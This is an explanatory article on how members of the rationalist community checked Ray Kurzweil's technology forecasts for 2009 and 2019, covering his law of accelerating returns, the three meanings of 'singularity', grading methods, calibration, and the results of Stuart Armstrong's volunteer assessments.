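# How the rationalist community has checked predictions about AI and the singularity

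## The claims, the community and what it takes to check a prediction

The rationalist community is a loose network of people who care about reasoning well and about the future of artificial intelligence (AI). It grew up around the blogs Overcoming Bias and Less Wrong. Since 2008, its members have checked whether predictions about technology for specific dates came true. They began with the American inventor Ray Kurzweil's long list of forecasts for 2009. They went on to collect predicted dates for human-level AI, known as AI timelines, to grade older futurists, and lately to grade scenarios written by members of the community.

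Kurzweil drew the community's attention because his forecasts were part of a larger argument. He holds that technological progress speeds up along a curve regular enough to forecast from, and that the curve leads within a few decades to the Singularity, a point at which machine intelligence transforms the world. If the gadgets he expected for 2009 arrived on time, that is some evidence for the curve. How much evidence depends on what "singularity" means and on several seemingly mundane choices about how to check the predictions.

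### Kurzweil and the law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil took up forecasting around 1980 to time his own inventions. He wrote in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010) that most inventions fail because they come too early or too late, so he started gathering data on how fast different technologies improve. He used the results in three books. The most relevant here is *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which he wrote in the mid to late 1990s and published in 1999. It contains hundreds of predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, on subjects from keyboards and memory chips to schools, warfare and the arts. The first two of those years have passed. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), Kurzweil has repeatedly predicted that an AI will do everything a human can by 2029 and that the Singularity will come in 2045.

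Kurzweil bases his dates on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) derives it from two feedback loops. In the first, engineers use the best tools of one generation to make the next, so progress speeds up as it goes. The result is exponential growth, in which technology improves by a constant factor each year, whereas most people expect it to improve by a constant amount. In the second, people put more money and effort into a technology as it gets cheaper and more useful, so the growth rate itself rises. Any one method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, eventually reaches its limits, but Kurzweil argues that this pushes researchers towards a new method, which continues the exponential growth.

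Kurzweil's best evidence came from computing. He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. It doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, covers only the last part of that record. Kurzweil counted chips as the fifth technology to continue the trend.

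He then generalised from computing to progress as a whole, assuming that its pace doubles every decade. He concluded that people would see a century of progress, at the pace of 2001, in 25 years. The arithmetic works if one counts each decade at the speed it reaches by its end, since ten years at double speed, ten at four times and five at eight times make 20 + 40 + 40 = 100. The same method gives his figure of about 20,000 years of progress for the whole century. If the pace doubles smoothly instead, the first hundred years of progress take roughly 30 years, and the whole century brings about 14,800 years of progress. The assumption that the pace doubles is weaker than the arithmetic, because Kurzweil measures overall progress by the rate of "paradigm shifts". Unlike computer speed per dollar, that rate depends on what one decides to count as a paradigm shift.

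By 2010 Kurzweil was stating the law more narrowly, as covering the price-performance and capacity of information technologies. The absence of eight-blade shavers therefore doesn't refute it, and it can't be used to predict which company or technical standard will win. Much of the 1999 book doesn't follow from the law alone. To predict that people would wear computers in their earrings, Kurzweil needed more than a curve for computation per dollar. He also had to guess what engineers would build with the computation and what customers would want.

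### Three meanings of "singularity"

Kurzweil traces the word "singularity" to the mathematician John von Neumann, who spoke in the 1950s of accelerating progress approaching an "essential singularity" in human history. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge used it in a 1986 novel and in a 1993 paper for a symposium that NASA organised. By 2007, people were using it for several different ideas. This irritated Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and one of the founders of the rationalist community, so he wrote a short essay sorting the ideas into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a stronger one (Yudkowsky, 2007).

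Accelerating change is Kurzweil's school of thought. Its core claim is that new technology speeds up the development of further technology, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. Its strong claim is that change also follows smooth curves, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a given technology, including AI, will arrive.

The intelligence explosion is the idea that minds smarter than ours would design still smarter ones. The British mathematician I. J. Good wrote about it in a 1965 paper, and Yudkowsky opens a later treatise on the subject with that paper. In the strong version, each improvement sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, like fissions in a nuclear chain reaction, and progress starts to happen at the speed of transistors. Yudkowsky lists Good and himself as the advocates.

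Vinge himself used "singularity" to mean an event horizon, the point at which technology improves on human intelligence and the future becomes stranger than most science fiction. The strong version of this claim is that nobody can predict that future at all, for the same reason that nobody can predict a chess computer's moves without playing at its level.

Yudkowsky thought that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. Anyone who extends Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe 2099 assumes that such a future is predictable, which contradicts the event horizon claim. They also assume that the curve keeps its shape after machines take over the research, which contradicts the intelligence explosion claim. Kurzweil does extend his curves that far. In his 2001 essay, he allows for scientists who think a thousand times faster and use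 the time to become more intelligent. He also grants that some people see an event horizon ahead, but he believes we can still make meaningful statements about what lies beyond it.

Checking forecasts for 2009 mainly tests the strong claim of accelerating change. Badly wrong dates would count against "fair precision", but the core claim could survive, because change might speed up without following a predictable timetable. It is hard to tell how much a failed forecast weakens even the strong claim, since a gadget may be missing because the curve was wrong or because people didn't want it. The results have almost no bearing on the intelligence explosion, which concerns what happens after technology improves on human intelligence. Nobody supposed that this would happen by 2009, so Kurzweil's score on gadgets could neither establish nor refute the idea. Checks of AI timelines are more relevant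 because they deal with when the process could begin. The strong form of the event horizon yields no forecasts of life beyond the threshold, so there is nothing to grade.

### The people and institutions

The list that prompted the checking came from outside the rationalist community proper. Bruce Klein founded the Immortality Institute in the early 2000s, one of its officers told Pellissier in *We Want to Stop Diseases that Hold Us Back at Every Age* (2016). The Institute ran an online forum on life extension. Its official mission was "to conquer the blight of involuntary death", as reprinted in Fight Aging!'s *Immortality Institute Redesign* (2008). In January 2011 it adopted LongeCity as a second name because the word "immortality" put people off, according to Lifespan Research Institute's *Longecity.org*.

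Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to July 2000. Yudkowsky worked there on how to make advanced AI safe. Because of its name, people confused the institute with Singularity University, a training venture that Kurzweil had set up with the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis. When the university bought the institute's annual conference, the institute agreed to change its name, and in January 2013 it announced that it would be called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2013).

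The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 to study large questions about civilisation's future. By the institute's own account, forecasting was among its subjects until it closed on 16 April 2024. Stuart Armstrong, who later organised the largest checks of Kurzweil's predictions, joined in 2011 as an AI safety researcher. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) also counts the November 2006 launch of the blog Overcoming Bias as part of the institute's outreach. The blog's main authors were Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. In February 2009 Yudkowsky's posts became the seed of a new community site, Less Wrong, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog. LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong* puts the site's peak in 2011–13, with over 15,000 page views a day, and its low point in 2016–17.

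Katja Grace and Paul Christiano founded AI Impacts, the youngest of these bodies, in 2014, and it has been based at MIRI. Its staff collect empirical evidence relevant to the future of AI and publish it on pages that, according to AI Impacts, they intend to keep revising.

These groups overlapped heavily and had their own views on the singularity. Yudkowsky belonged to a rival school of singularity thought, so a low score for Kurzweil would have done him little harm and might have helped to keep the schools distinct. This is a reason to care about who judged the predictions and under what rules, though it doesn't make the checks wrong.

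### The steps of a check

A checker starts by turning prose into a list of statements. There is no agreed way to do this, and lists drawn from the same book have differed widely in length. The list from the Immortality Institute forum, which Yudkowsky reposted in *Disappointment in the Future* (2008), had 31 items by one reader's count. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reported a self-assessment by Kurzweil of 108 predictions, his 2010 essay has 147, and Armstrong got 172 statements.

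A forecaster's score depends on how the text is divided into predictions. Kurzweil wrote that personal computers would come in many sizes and shapes and would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery. This is at least half right if the claim about sizes and shapes is scored separately, but as a single prediction it fails if computers are not commonly embedded in jewellery. Splitting gives credit for the parts a forecaster got right, but it also rewards easy claims, and a prediction meant to support a larger thesis arguably has to hold as a whole. The score also depends on which passages are checked. A reviewer at Fourmilab (2011) took the predictions from the timeline at the back of the book and remarked that many in the main text were more ambitious.

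Next the checker has to decide what each statement means. A commenter on Armstrong's results post, *Assessing Kurzweil*, pointed out that "X is Y" can mean that X is always, usually or sometimes Y, or that it was Y at least once. The reader who counted 31 items on the forum's list found two of them correct on a strict reading and nine on a generous one. In the methods post, *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Armstrong told his assessors to treat a prediction as an act of communication. They were to ask what someone in 1999 would have taken "routinely" to mean, and whether that person could have profited from believing the prediction. They were not to give ambiguous predictions the benefit of the doubt. His example was "Two mighty towers will fall", which sounds like foresight only to someone who already knows about 11 September 2001.

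Kurzweil argues instead that a music player or a smartphone should count as a personal computer, whatever shops call it, because it is a computer and is personal. Armstrong's own test partly supports him, since a cheap phone of 2008 could outperform a desktop machine of 1999. But a reader in 1999 might not have pictured a phone on seeing the words "personal computer".

Judging dates takes the same care. Armstrong allowed two extra years, to 2011, because he thought Kurzweil had forced many predictions into a ten-year format. Kurzweil goes further and calls a prediction "essentially correct" if it looks likely to come true within a couple of years of its date. He says he was forecasting by decades, and that his critics had expected these things to take many decades or never to happen. But he also holds that most inventors fail because of bad timing. A short delay is a small error when the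 comparison is with his critics' expectations, but a larger one when testing the strong claim of accelerating change, which is about timing.

Someone then resolves each statement, which means judging it true, false or undecidable. Armstrong used a five-point scale from "true" to "false", with "cannot decide" in the middle. He told assessors to use the neighbouring predictions for context but to judge only the statement itself. The next step is to count the results, and an unbiased count needs either every statement or a random sample. Kurzweil reasonably complains about a critic who discussed eight of the 147 predictions, five of them as failures.

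The last step is to compare the count with a baseline, such as what other informed people expected at the time or the result of a simple extrapolation. Early checkers mostly skipped this step, though one commenter on Armstrong's methods post proposed using Joseph McMoneagle, a self-described psychic who had published a book of dated technology predictions in 1998, as a control group.

### Hit rate, calibration and difficulty

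Suppose a forecaster publishes ten claims, gives each a 90% chance, and six come true. The hit rate, the share of resolved predictions that were correct, is 60%. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and results, is poor here because someone who says 90% should be right about nine times in ten. Bad luck could explain the gap, but if the claims were independent and each had a 90% chance, six or fewer would come true only about once in 80 tries. Real claims are seldom independent. Several of Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 depend on speech recognition alone, so one misjudgement about it could make them all wrong.

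The Brier score puts a number on this. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the claim came true and 0 if it did not:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

A lower score is better. At 90% confidence, each of the six hits adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each of the four misses adds 0.9² = 0.81, for a total of 3.30 and a score of 0.33. If the forecaster had said 60% each time, the score would have been 0.24. Saying 50% to everything earns 0.25, so the confident forecaster did worse than someone who claimed to know nothing. The hit rate is 60% in all three cases, so it doesn't reflect these differences.

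Neither number measures difficulty, which is how far a prediction departed from what informed people already expected. If well-read contemporaries had given each of the ten claims a 10% chance, their score would be 0.49, and the forecaster's 0.33 would be clearly better. If they had instead given 95% to the six that came true and 5% to the four that failed, they would have scored 0.0025, and the forecaster would have added only mistakes to what they already expected.

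Armstrong deliberately did not account for how difficult each prediction was. He had assessors mark "Computers will get faster" as a true prediction, because much that looks obvious in hindsight was not obvious beforehand, and volunteers in 2012 would have struggled to tell the difference. A high hit rate may therefore reflect either a good theory or a stock of safe bets. The IEEE Spectrum article suggested safe bets, complaining in a passage highlighted by the Slashdot user wjousts that Kurzweil's clearest successes often lacked originality. Settling the question would require other people's forecasts of the same things from the late 1990s and, as a commenter on *Disappointment in the Future* observed, a probability from Kurzweil for each prediction. He gave none, so his graders had only hit rates to go on.

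## The first checks of Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009

In May 2008 a user of the Immortality Institute's forum listed Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 from *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Fourteen of the 31 items describe how people would carry, wear, talk to and read from computers. Seven are about disability, including predictions of palm-sized reading machines for the blind and live transcripts for the deaf. The rest are about schools, telephones, virtual reality, online shopping, highways that would drive the car, and a growing neo-Luddite movement.

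The user left out Kurzweil's predictions about war, medicine and the arts, and shortened many of the others. For example, one entry on the list was that people commonly use telephones that translate. The wording Kurzweil later quoted from the book is harder to satisfy, because it also requires that people use them for many pairs of languages and that any personal computer can routinely do the same. The list was therefore one reader's incomplete notes, not a random sample of the predictions.

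### Yudkowsky's moral and his readers' objections

Michael Anissimov of the Singularity Institute wrote about the list on his blog, Accelerating Future. Yudkowsky reposted it on Overcoming Bias on 1 December 2008 as *Disappointment in the Future*. With a year still to go, he didn't grade the items and wrote only that it was not looking good. He was more interested in why such checks are rare. He argued that a television station interviewing a pundit has no reason to show what the pundit predicted three years earlier, because viewers watch the forecast as entertainment on the day it airs.

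As his moral, he asked where Kurzweil had got all these "burdensome details". The phrase refers to the fact that each added detail makes a forecast more vivid but can only make the whole less likely. In one item on the list, students of all ages own a computer that is thin and soft, weighs under a pound, and takes its input mainly by voice and from a pencil-like pointer. If each of those five details had an 80% chance and they were independent, the chance of all five holding would be about one in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

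Yudkowsky also warned that the failures did not mean technological progress is naturally slow. He told readers not to replace Kurzweil's future with an amazing one of their own either, since forming true beliefs about the future takes far more work than that and the information is often unavailable. One commenter joked that Yudkowsky had a stake in the first warning, because his institute expected machine intelligence to "foom", or improve itself explosively, and would not want people to think that impossible.

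Another commenter gave some support for it by splitting the list into 7 purely technical predictions and 24 about how people would live and work. Kurzweil got 6 of the technical predictions right and, counting half points, 5 of the social ones. The commenter thought that in 12 of 18 social failures, the technology existed but people hadn't adopted it as Kurzweil expected. Nearly all of the other six depended on speech recognition. If that is right, hardware could have been on schedule in 2008 even though most of Kurzweil's predictions about how people would live and work had not come true.

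The failures in speech recognition were awkward for Kurzweil because he had built commercial systems for it. Six of the 31 items, from dictated text to translating telephones, need a computer that understands speech. One commenter linked the failures to the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that experts with a single big idea ("hedgehogs") tend to do badly in their own specialty. Another blamed weak demand, saying that dictation software had become very accurate since 1999 but most people still found a keyboard more useful. This commenter argued that people underestimate friction, so anyone worried about a sudden takeoff in nanotechnology should remember the modest success of the dictation program Dragon NaturallySpeaking. That is close to the inference that Yudkowsky had warned against. The comparison is loose, because dictation was held back by a lack of demand, and a technology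 that improves itself might not have to wait for customers.

Several readers thought the verdict was premature, arguing that if progress is exponential, much of it comes at the end. With one doubling a year, about half of a decade's total gain in computing power does come in the tenth year. But products in common use in 2009 would usually have been on sale for some time before then, so a reader in December 2008 could reasonably expect to see early versions of most of what was on the list.

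Readers' tallies for the same predictions ranged from 6% to 35% correct. The strict count was two correct, and the generous count was nine. One reader estimated that about one in six had come true and that another sixth would likely follow within five to eight years. The commenter who separated technical from social predictions counted 11 out of 31 as correct.

Opinions varied even more outside the community. In *A Look Back At Kurzweil's Predictions For 2009*, posted on the technology news site Slashdot, marciot (2009) credited Kurzweil with foreseeing portable computers, wireless networks and worries about privacy, but thought he was far off on speech. One reader replied that Kurzweil had got about 3 out of 40 right. Another found the predictions eerily good, reasoning that most forecasts made a decade ahead are right only once in ten or twenty tries. Readers even disagreed about whether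 a worldwide wireless network existed. One complained that Wi-Fi hotspots were hard to find, and another described sending a photograph of a pelican from a beach in rural Australia to a small town in Spain.

### Anissimov's seven failures

Anissimov wanted futurists to stop telling stories of this kind. In July 2009 he and four co-authors presented a paper, *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism* (Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues, 2009), at a conference in Spain. *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism* proposed replacing storytelling with "heavy-tailed, high-dimensional probability distributions", which spread probability over many uncertain quantities at once and keep a fair amount for extreme outcomes. It also introduced The Uncertain Future, a web application built on structured probability models. If a forecaster gives a distribution for the year in which half of all text will be dictated, readers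 can later measure how early, late or unsure the forecast was. Because Kurzweil wrote his forecasts as scenes ("it is now 2009"), readers can only argue about whether the scene matches.

In January 2010, with the decade over, Anissimov posted seven of Kurzweil's predictions that seemed to him to have failed:

- Computers are commonly embedded in clothing and jewellery.
- People create most text by speaking.
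- Eyeglasses with built-in displays project images into the eye.
- Three-dimensional chips are in common use.
- People commonly use translating telephones.
- Intelligent roads drive cars over long distances.
- Unmanned intelligent aircraft dominate warfare.

Anissimov complained that he had never seen Kurzweil plainly admit to being wrong, and thought Kurzweil would benefit from doing so. According to IEEE Spectrum, he seemed to admire Kurzweil but believed futurists should answer for their statements.

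Kurzweil replied by letter on 17 January. He wrote that he supported accountability, but that a review had to be free of selection bias and "myopic" readings of the words. He had made 108 predictions, not seven, and he scored them himself. In October, his *How My Predictions Are Faring* raised the count to 147.

| Kurzweil's own rating | Letter, January 2010 | Essay, October 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 89 (82%) | 115 (78%) |
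| Essentially correct | 13 (12%) | 12 (8%) |
| Partly correct | 3 (3%) | 17 (12%) |
| About ten years off | 2 (2%) | not used |
| Wrong | 1 (1%) | 3 (2%) |
| Total | 108 | 147 |

Adding the top two rows gives 94% in January and 86% in October.

Kurzweil's complaint about selection is valid but limited. If Anissimov had drawn seven predictions at random, seven failures would have been strong evidence against Kurzweil's record, since the letter allows for only six in the whole set. But Anissimov went looking for failures, so nobody can infer from them how the other 101 predictions turned out. The seven failures are compatible with an excellent record, because if Anissimov was right about all of them and Kurzweil graded the others correctly, at least 95 of the 108 predictions (88%) were still correct or essentially correct.

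They are also compatible with a very poor record, and Kurzweil's complaint doesn't address whether those seven predictions failed, as Anissimov had suggested. To answer him, Kurzweil had to defend each prediction individually.

### Kurzweil's 147 ratings

The Bean Stalk (2011), a small blog, accused Kurzweil of inflating the number of predictions so that nobody could go through them all. The blogger counted only the 12 that Kurzweil had set apart in the book, and judged most of them wrong. Kurzweil did divide his text finely, rating half-sentences separately, such as the clause that a computer "also serves as her phone". But this didn't improve his score. His percentage fell as the count rose, mostly because the "partly correct" group grew from 3 to 17.

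The finer division did produce repeats. Kurzweil marked himself correct on three predictions that covered nearly the same fact: that virtual reality would not yet offer a satisfactory sense of touch, that this lack would keep virtual sex out of the mainstream, and that touch in virtual reality would still be limited. All three were also predictions that something would *not* happen, which are legitimate but often easier to get right.

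Several of Kurzweil's other ratings are hard to reconcile with his own evidence. He rated as correct his prediction that telephone calls would routinely include high-resolution moving images, but noted that most American wireless carriers did not yet offer mobile video calls. He gave the same rating to his prediction that computers would routinely have cameras and reliably recognise their owners' faces, although he wrote that such recognition was perhaps not yet in wide use. He said that virtual environments with full visual realism had replaced the chat rooms of the 1990s. His evidence included a projection system for giving speeches remotely, but he believed he was the only speaker in the world with one in a personal office.

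Kurzweil also used "partly correct" generously. He had predicted that music generated from the listener's brainwaves would be a popular genre by 2009. He reported that the company behind the technology, on whose board he had once sat, never brought it to market and was now inactive. Most graders would call that prediction false, but he did not count it among his three failures.

To his credit, Kurzweil published a verdict and his reasons for each prediction, in almost 150 pages, which allows others to find these problems. His concessions are also more credible than his claims of success, because he had an incentive not to make them. He rated 20 of the 147 predictions as less than essentially correct, so 86% is a plausible upper limit on his hit rate. It is a useful estimate only if one trusts his "correct" ratings.

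### Computers in clothing and jewellery

The first item on Anissimov's list shows how the ratings came about. Kurzweil's examples of jewellery included wristwatches, rings and earrings, and he rated the prediction "correct" rather than "essentially correct".

Kurzweil defends the prediction by comparing 2009 with the 1990s, when, he says, portable computers were large and heavy and people carried them under their arms. By 2009 people carried them in shirt pockets and on belt loops, and wore iPod nanos on their blouses or sleeves. Manufacturers had put processors into hearing aids, a running shoe that adjusted its own firmness, and a jacket with iPod controls in the sleeve. One clothing company sold jackets, vests and trousers with as many as 24 hidden pockets for gadgets. A market research firm counted about 500 million processors in the "wearable market segment" in 2009. Kurzweil also points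 out that he predicted such computers would be common, not that all computers would be like this.

Even if a phone or a music player counts as a personal computer, a phone carried in a pocket is not embedded in clothing, however common phones were. The running shoe had an embedded chip, but few people owned the shoe, and the chip only adjusted it. The figure of 500 million shows that wearable processors were common, but not that they were personal computers or that anyone wore them in rings and earrings. Kurzweil has an example for each part of the prediction, but no example that fits all of it.

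IEEE Spectrum noted that smartphones and pocket organisers emerged in the mid-1990s. If a pocket computer counts as embedded in clothing, the prediction had begun to come true before the book was published. A reader in 1999 would more likely have imagined computers built into things people already wore. On that reading, Kurzweil was right about the range of sizes and shapes but not about clothing and jewellery, so "partly correct" seems fair.

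Kurzweil also forecast that three-dimensional chips, which stack circuits in layers, would be in common use in 2009. In his January letter he wrote that many if not most semiconductors made at the time were 3D chips. By October he had narrowed the claim to most of those made for image sensors and tiny mechanical devices, and he quoted a forecast that one kind of 3D chip would have 6% of the semiconductor market by 2015. IEEE Spectrum cited a similar forecast against him, which gave 3D chips a quarter of the memory market by 2015 and about 6% of everything else. A technology that analysts expected to reach 6% in five years was not yet in common use, but Kurzweil still rated his forecast "correct".

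### What counts as late

Kurzweil's other main argument is that his critics, who said his predictions would take decades or centuries to come true, were more wrong than he was. He illustrates this with his bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029. If one passed in 2033, he would lose the money, but he thinks his vision of the future would still be essentially correct.

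That argument seems fair for the Turing test. Four years is a small error on a forecast made 30 years ahead, and Kapor expected something very different. It is less persuasive for the gadgets of 2009. A three-year error is almost a third of a ten-year forecast, and few informed people in 1999 can have thought that lighter laptops or electronic books were centuries away. Kurzweil's best example is the self-driving car, which he says people then considered crazy, but he marked that prediction wrong.

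The argument is weakest for predictions that come straight from Kurzweil's curves, because all they predict is when something will happen. He was roughly right that $1,000 would buy a computer capable of about a trillion calculations per second by 2009, when a $500 graphics card could roughly manage this, at least at peak speed. He also expected supercomputers to reach 20 quadrillion calculations per second (20 petaflops), his estimate of the capacity of the human brain, by then, but the machine he cites in his defence, IBM's Sequoia, was not due to start work until 2012. If computing power doubles every year, as Kurzweil holds, a three-year delay means that supercomputers had only an eighth of the predicted power in 2009.

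The Newsweek writer Daniel Lyons called this prediction and a couple of others "wildly, laughably wrong", as Kurzweil recounts in a reply posted by the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation. That is too harsh for an error of three years. But Kurzweil kept changing his definition of "essentially correct". In January 2010 it meant that a prediction would come true within just a few years, and in October within a year or a couple of years. By March 2012, in a reply excerpted in 33rd Square's *Ray Kurzweil Defends His Predictions* (2012), it meant that the prediction had come true in 2010 or 2011. Sequoia started too late to meet that last definition. The number of essentially correct predictions nevertheless stayed at 12, although Kurzweil had assigned those ratings in 2010, when he could only forecast that the predictions would soon come true.

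Almost any prediction of something that eventually gets invented will pass if there is no fixed limit on how late it can be. When Less Wrong reran Yudkowsky's post in 2012, a commenter on *[SEQ RERUN] Disappointment in the Future* was surprised by how many of the items that were false in 2009 were coming true. In 2023 a commenter on the original post thought that the list no longer looked bad and was just about 20 years early. Both comments suggest that Kurzweil was right about the direction of technology, but an error of 20 years on a ten-year forecast refutes his claim that he can predict when things will happen.

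### Two reviews from the press

In late 2010 John Rennie, a former editor in chief of Scientific American, reviewed Kurzweil's record for IEEE Spectrum. He worked from the January letter, without the longer analysis. He agreed that Kurzweil had got a lot right, but found that clearly true statements were repeatedly mixed with others that were somewhat off.

Rennie's main charge was that Kurzweil interprets words loosely or strictly as it suits him. When critics challenged his prediction about eyeglass displays, Kurzweil held to the exact wording and replied that he had never said they would be common. His prediction about translating telephones did include the word "commonly", and there he pointed to smartphone apps released at the end of 2009, while conceding that one could quibble about how common their use was. Each defence is arguable on its own, but together they make it very hard for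 a prediction to fail.

Rennie also found a case where it was unclear what Kurzweil had predicted. In the main text of the 1999 book, Kurzweil suggested only that a new class of drugs would help to reduce cancer. In a playful dialogue in the same book, a woman from the future calls this an understatement because such drugs have eliminated most forms of cancer as a major killer. Kurzweil answers that he wasn't willing to make that prediction. A hostile grader would still score the stronger claim in the dialogue, though a generous one would use the main text.

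Rennie was the first of these reviewers to seriously consider how hard the predictions were to make. Admirers often credit Kurzweil with predicting, in a 1990 book, that people would use networked computers for everyday business. But the French government had been giving telephone subscribers free terminals since 1981, and by 1987 the French were using almost three million of them to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers. Rennie granted that earlier examples don't discredit the prediction, but they do reduce how much credit it earns. He chose this case himself, though, as Anissimov had chosen his seven, so it can't show how many of Kurzweil's successes were easy.

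In March 2012, Forbes published Alex Knapp's review "Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2009 Were Mostly Inaccurate", which covered 12 predictions and found most of them wrong. Kurzweil asked to respond, and Knapp published the reply in full the next day. Kurzweil reasonably objected that Knapp had treated bioengineering as if it meant only gene therapy, which excluded the use of stem cells to repair damaged hearts. He also cited the video game Guitar Hero to defend a prediction about musicians who play along with computers, which is a stretch. Knapp had called the prediction about dictation "not even close", and Kurzweil replied that people were dictating text messages to their phones. That was true, but he had predicted that people would create most text by voice.

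Knapp and Kurzweil disagreed most about the economy. The New Atlantis, a journal whose bloggers had once planned a similar review, highlighted Knapp's verdict on the prediction that computing would bring continued economic expansion and falling prices outside the computer industry. Knapp judged it "wrong in every way", because the technology bubble had burst and a decade of stagnation had followed. In his 2010 essay, Kurzweil had rated a closely related prediction correct. By his figures, American output grew by 21% in real terms between 1999 and 2009 and fell only in the last year. "Stagnation" is therefore too strong, but growth of about 1.9% a year, or 0.9% per person, is poor evidence of accelerating returns. Neither man tested Kurzweil's further claim that the knowledge content of goods and services would cause the growth.

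To support his figure of 86%, Kurzweil referred Forbes readers to a "detailed and carefully researched" report, which he had written himself. The New Atlantis noted that he had not mentioned this.

Kurzweil attributed much of the disagreement to critics picking out his failures, but he and the forum's readers also scored the same predictions differently. In his essay, he rated at least 15 of the 31 items on the forum's list as correct or essentially correct, while the readers who scored the list in its comments found between 2 and 11 correct in total. Timing accounts for part of the gap, since most of the comments came before the iPad and the first popular translation apps. The rest depends on what "commonly", "routinely" and "computer" mean. Settling that would take several graders with no stake in the answer, working separately so that one could see how far they agreed. Armstrong began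 recruiting volunteers for such a test in 2012.

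## Volunteers grade Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 and 2019

In 2012, before asking for help, Armstrong graded a sample of the predictions himself. He counted 63 paragraphs of predictions in the chapter "2009" of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and drew ten at random. The random draw dealt with Kurzweil's complaint about selection, because neither a critic nor an admirer had chosen the cases. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, he judged five of the ten true to some extent, four false to some extent, and one impossible to classify.

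Armstrong gave credit for partial success. He rated Kurzweil's prediction that cables would be disappearing "weakly true" because wireless components had become more common, though his own office was full of cables. He gave the same rating to a prediction about talking assistants with animated faces, because Apple's Siri matched it except for the face. The one paragraph he couldn't classify was about the economy. Its first statement was true, the next, about the underclass, was true or false depending on the measure, and he found the last almost impossible to check.

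Ten draws can't pin down a hit rate. Armstrong started by treating every rate *p* from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then updated on his ten verdicts:

$$P(p \mid \text{verdicts}) \propto p^5(1-p)^5 + p^6(1-p)^4$$

The first term counts the unclassifiable paragraph as false, and the second counts it as true. The distribution has an average of just under 55%, and its middle 95% runs from about 27% to 81%. Kurzweil's figure of 86% is at the 99th percentile. After Armstrong changed two of the ten verdicts in Kurzweil's favour, 86% was still at the 94th percentile. The pilot therefore cast doubt on Kurzweil's self-assessment but did not show whether his record was poor or good.

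One reader graded the same ten paragraphs before looking at Armstrong's verdicts and put Kurzweil's accuracy at 10–20%. This reader required every part of a paragraph to be basically right, whereas Armstrong required only most of it to be. Another reader gave Kurzweil four out of ten and considered that generous. Armstrong had thought he was being too strict, and he took the replies as a sign of how subjective the grading was.

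### Nine volunteers and 531 verdicts

For the full test, Armstrong broke the chapter into 172 short statements and advertised for volunteers on Less Wrong and on a Reddit forum about futurology. According to his methods post, *Assessing Kurzweil*, nine of the 18 people who offered to help graded statements. Each received the numbers 1 to 172 in a different random order and worked down the list. This kept them from choosing statements they knew or liked, so even someone who stopped after ten had graded a random sample. The volunteers broke the order only three times, apparently by accident.

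The volunteers produced 531 verdicts, an average of 59 each. One of them, Olivia Schaefer, graded all 172 statements, almost a third of the total verdicts. To check whether she had skewed the results, Armstrong also averaged them person by person, which changed the percentages by only about one point.

Meanwhile, Malo Bourgon set up a separate grading on Youtopia, a site where volunteers earned points for altruistic work. About five people there gave 204 verdicts, 33 of them second opinions. They could choose which statements to grade, and they didn't get the instruction to judge each statement independently of the ones around it.

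The table shows the results, published in January 2013, next to those of a later grading of Kurzweil's forecasts for 2019. The last row gives the hit rates, excluding undecided verdicts.

| Verdict | 2009 forecasts, nine volunteers | 2009 forecasts, Youtopia | 2019 forecasts, 34 volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| True or weakly true | 42% | 30% | 24% |
| Cannot decide | 11% | 13% | 10% |
| Weakly false | 14% | 16% | 15% |
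| False | 32% | 41% | 52% |
| Hit rate among decided verdicts | 48% | 34% | 26% |

Armstrong trusts the nine volunteers more than the Youtopia group because the nine worked in random order. But the order can't explain much of the gap between the two groups' grades, since the Youtopia group covered every statement but one. The gap must come mainly from the people or the instructions. A grader who sees that a paragraph's main claim failed may mark down the harmless claims around it, and only the nine volunteers had instructions not to do this.

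Both groups put Kurzweil far below his own 86%. Even if every statement that the nine couldn't decide had been true, his score would have been 54%. The 86% figure has persisted anyway. The programmer Dan Luu, in *futurist predictions*, quotes Kurzweil's business partner Peter Diamandis calling it "stunning", while Luu's own grading gave 7%. Armstrong thought Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very poor at judging his own results.

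### Thirty-four volunteers and the forecasts for 2019

In 2020 Gwern, a pseudonymous writer and longtime Less Wrong member, commented under the earlier results that Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 could now be checked. That April, Armstrong took up the suggestion in *Call for volunteers assessing Kurzweil 2019*. The pandemic had just closed many offices, and he noted that many people had extra time. He split the predictions into 105 statements and kept the random order and five-point scale from the earlier assessment. Of the 46 people who signed up, 34 returned a total of 3,078 verdicts, and 24 of those volunteers graded every statement.

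The volunteers rated Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 as much less accurate than those for 2009. According to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, they rated 12% of the predictions true, 12% weakly true, 15% weakly false and 52% false, and couldn't decide on 10%. One reader, after seeing only the chart for 2009, had written down a guess that the 2019 results would be worse, with 35–45% false, but even this was too optimistic.

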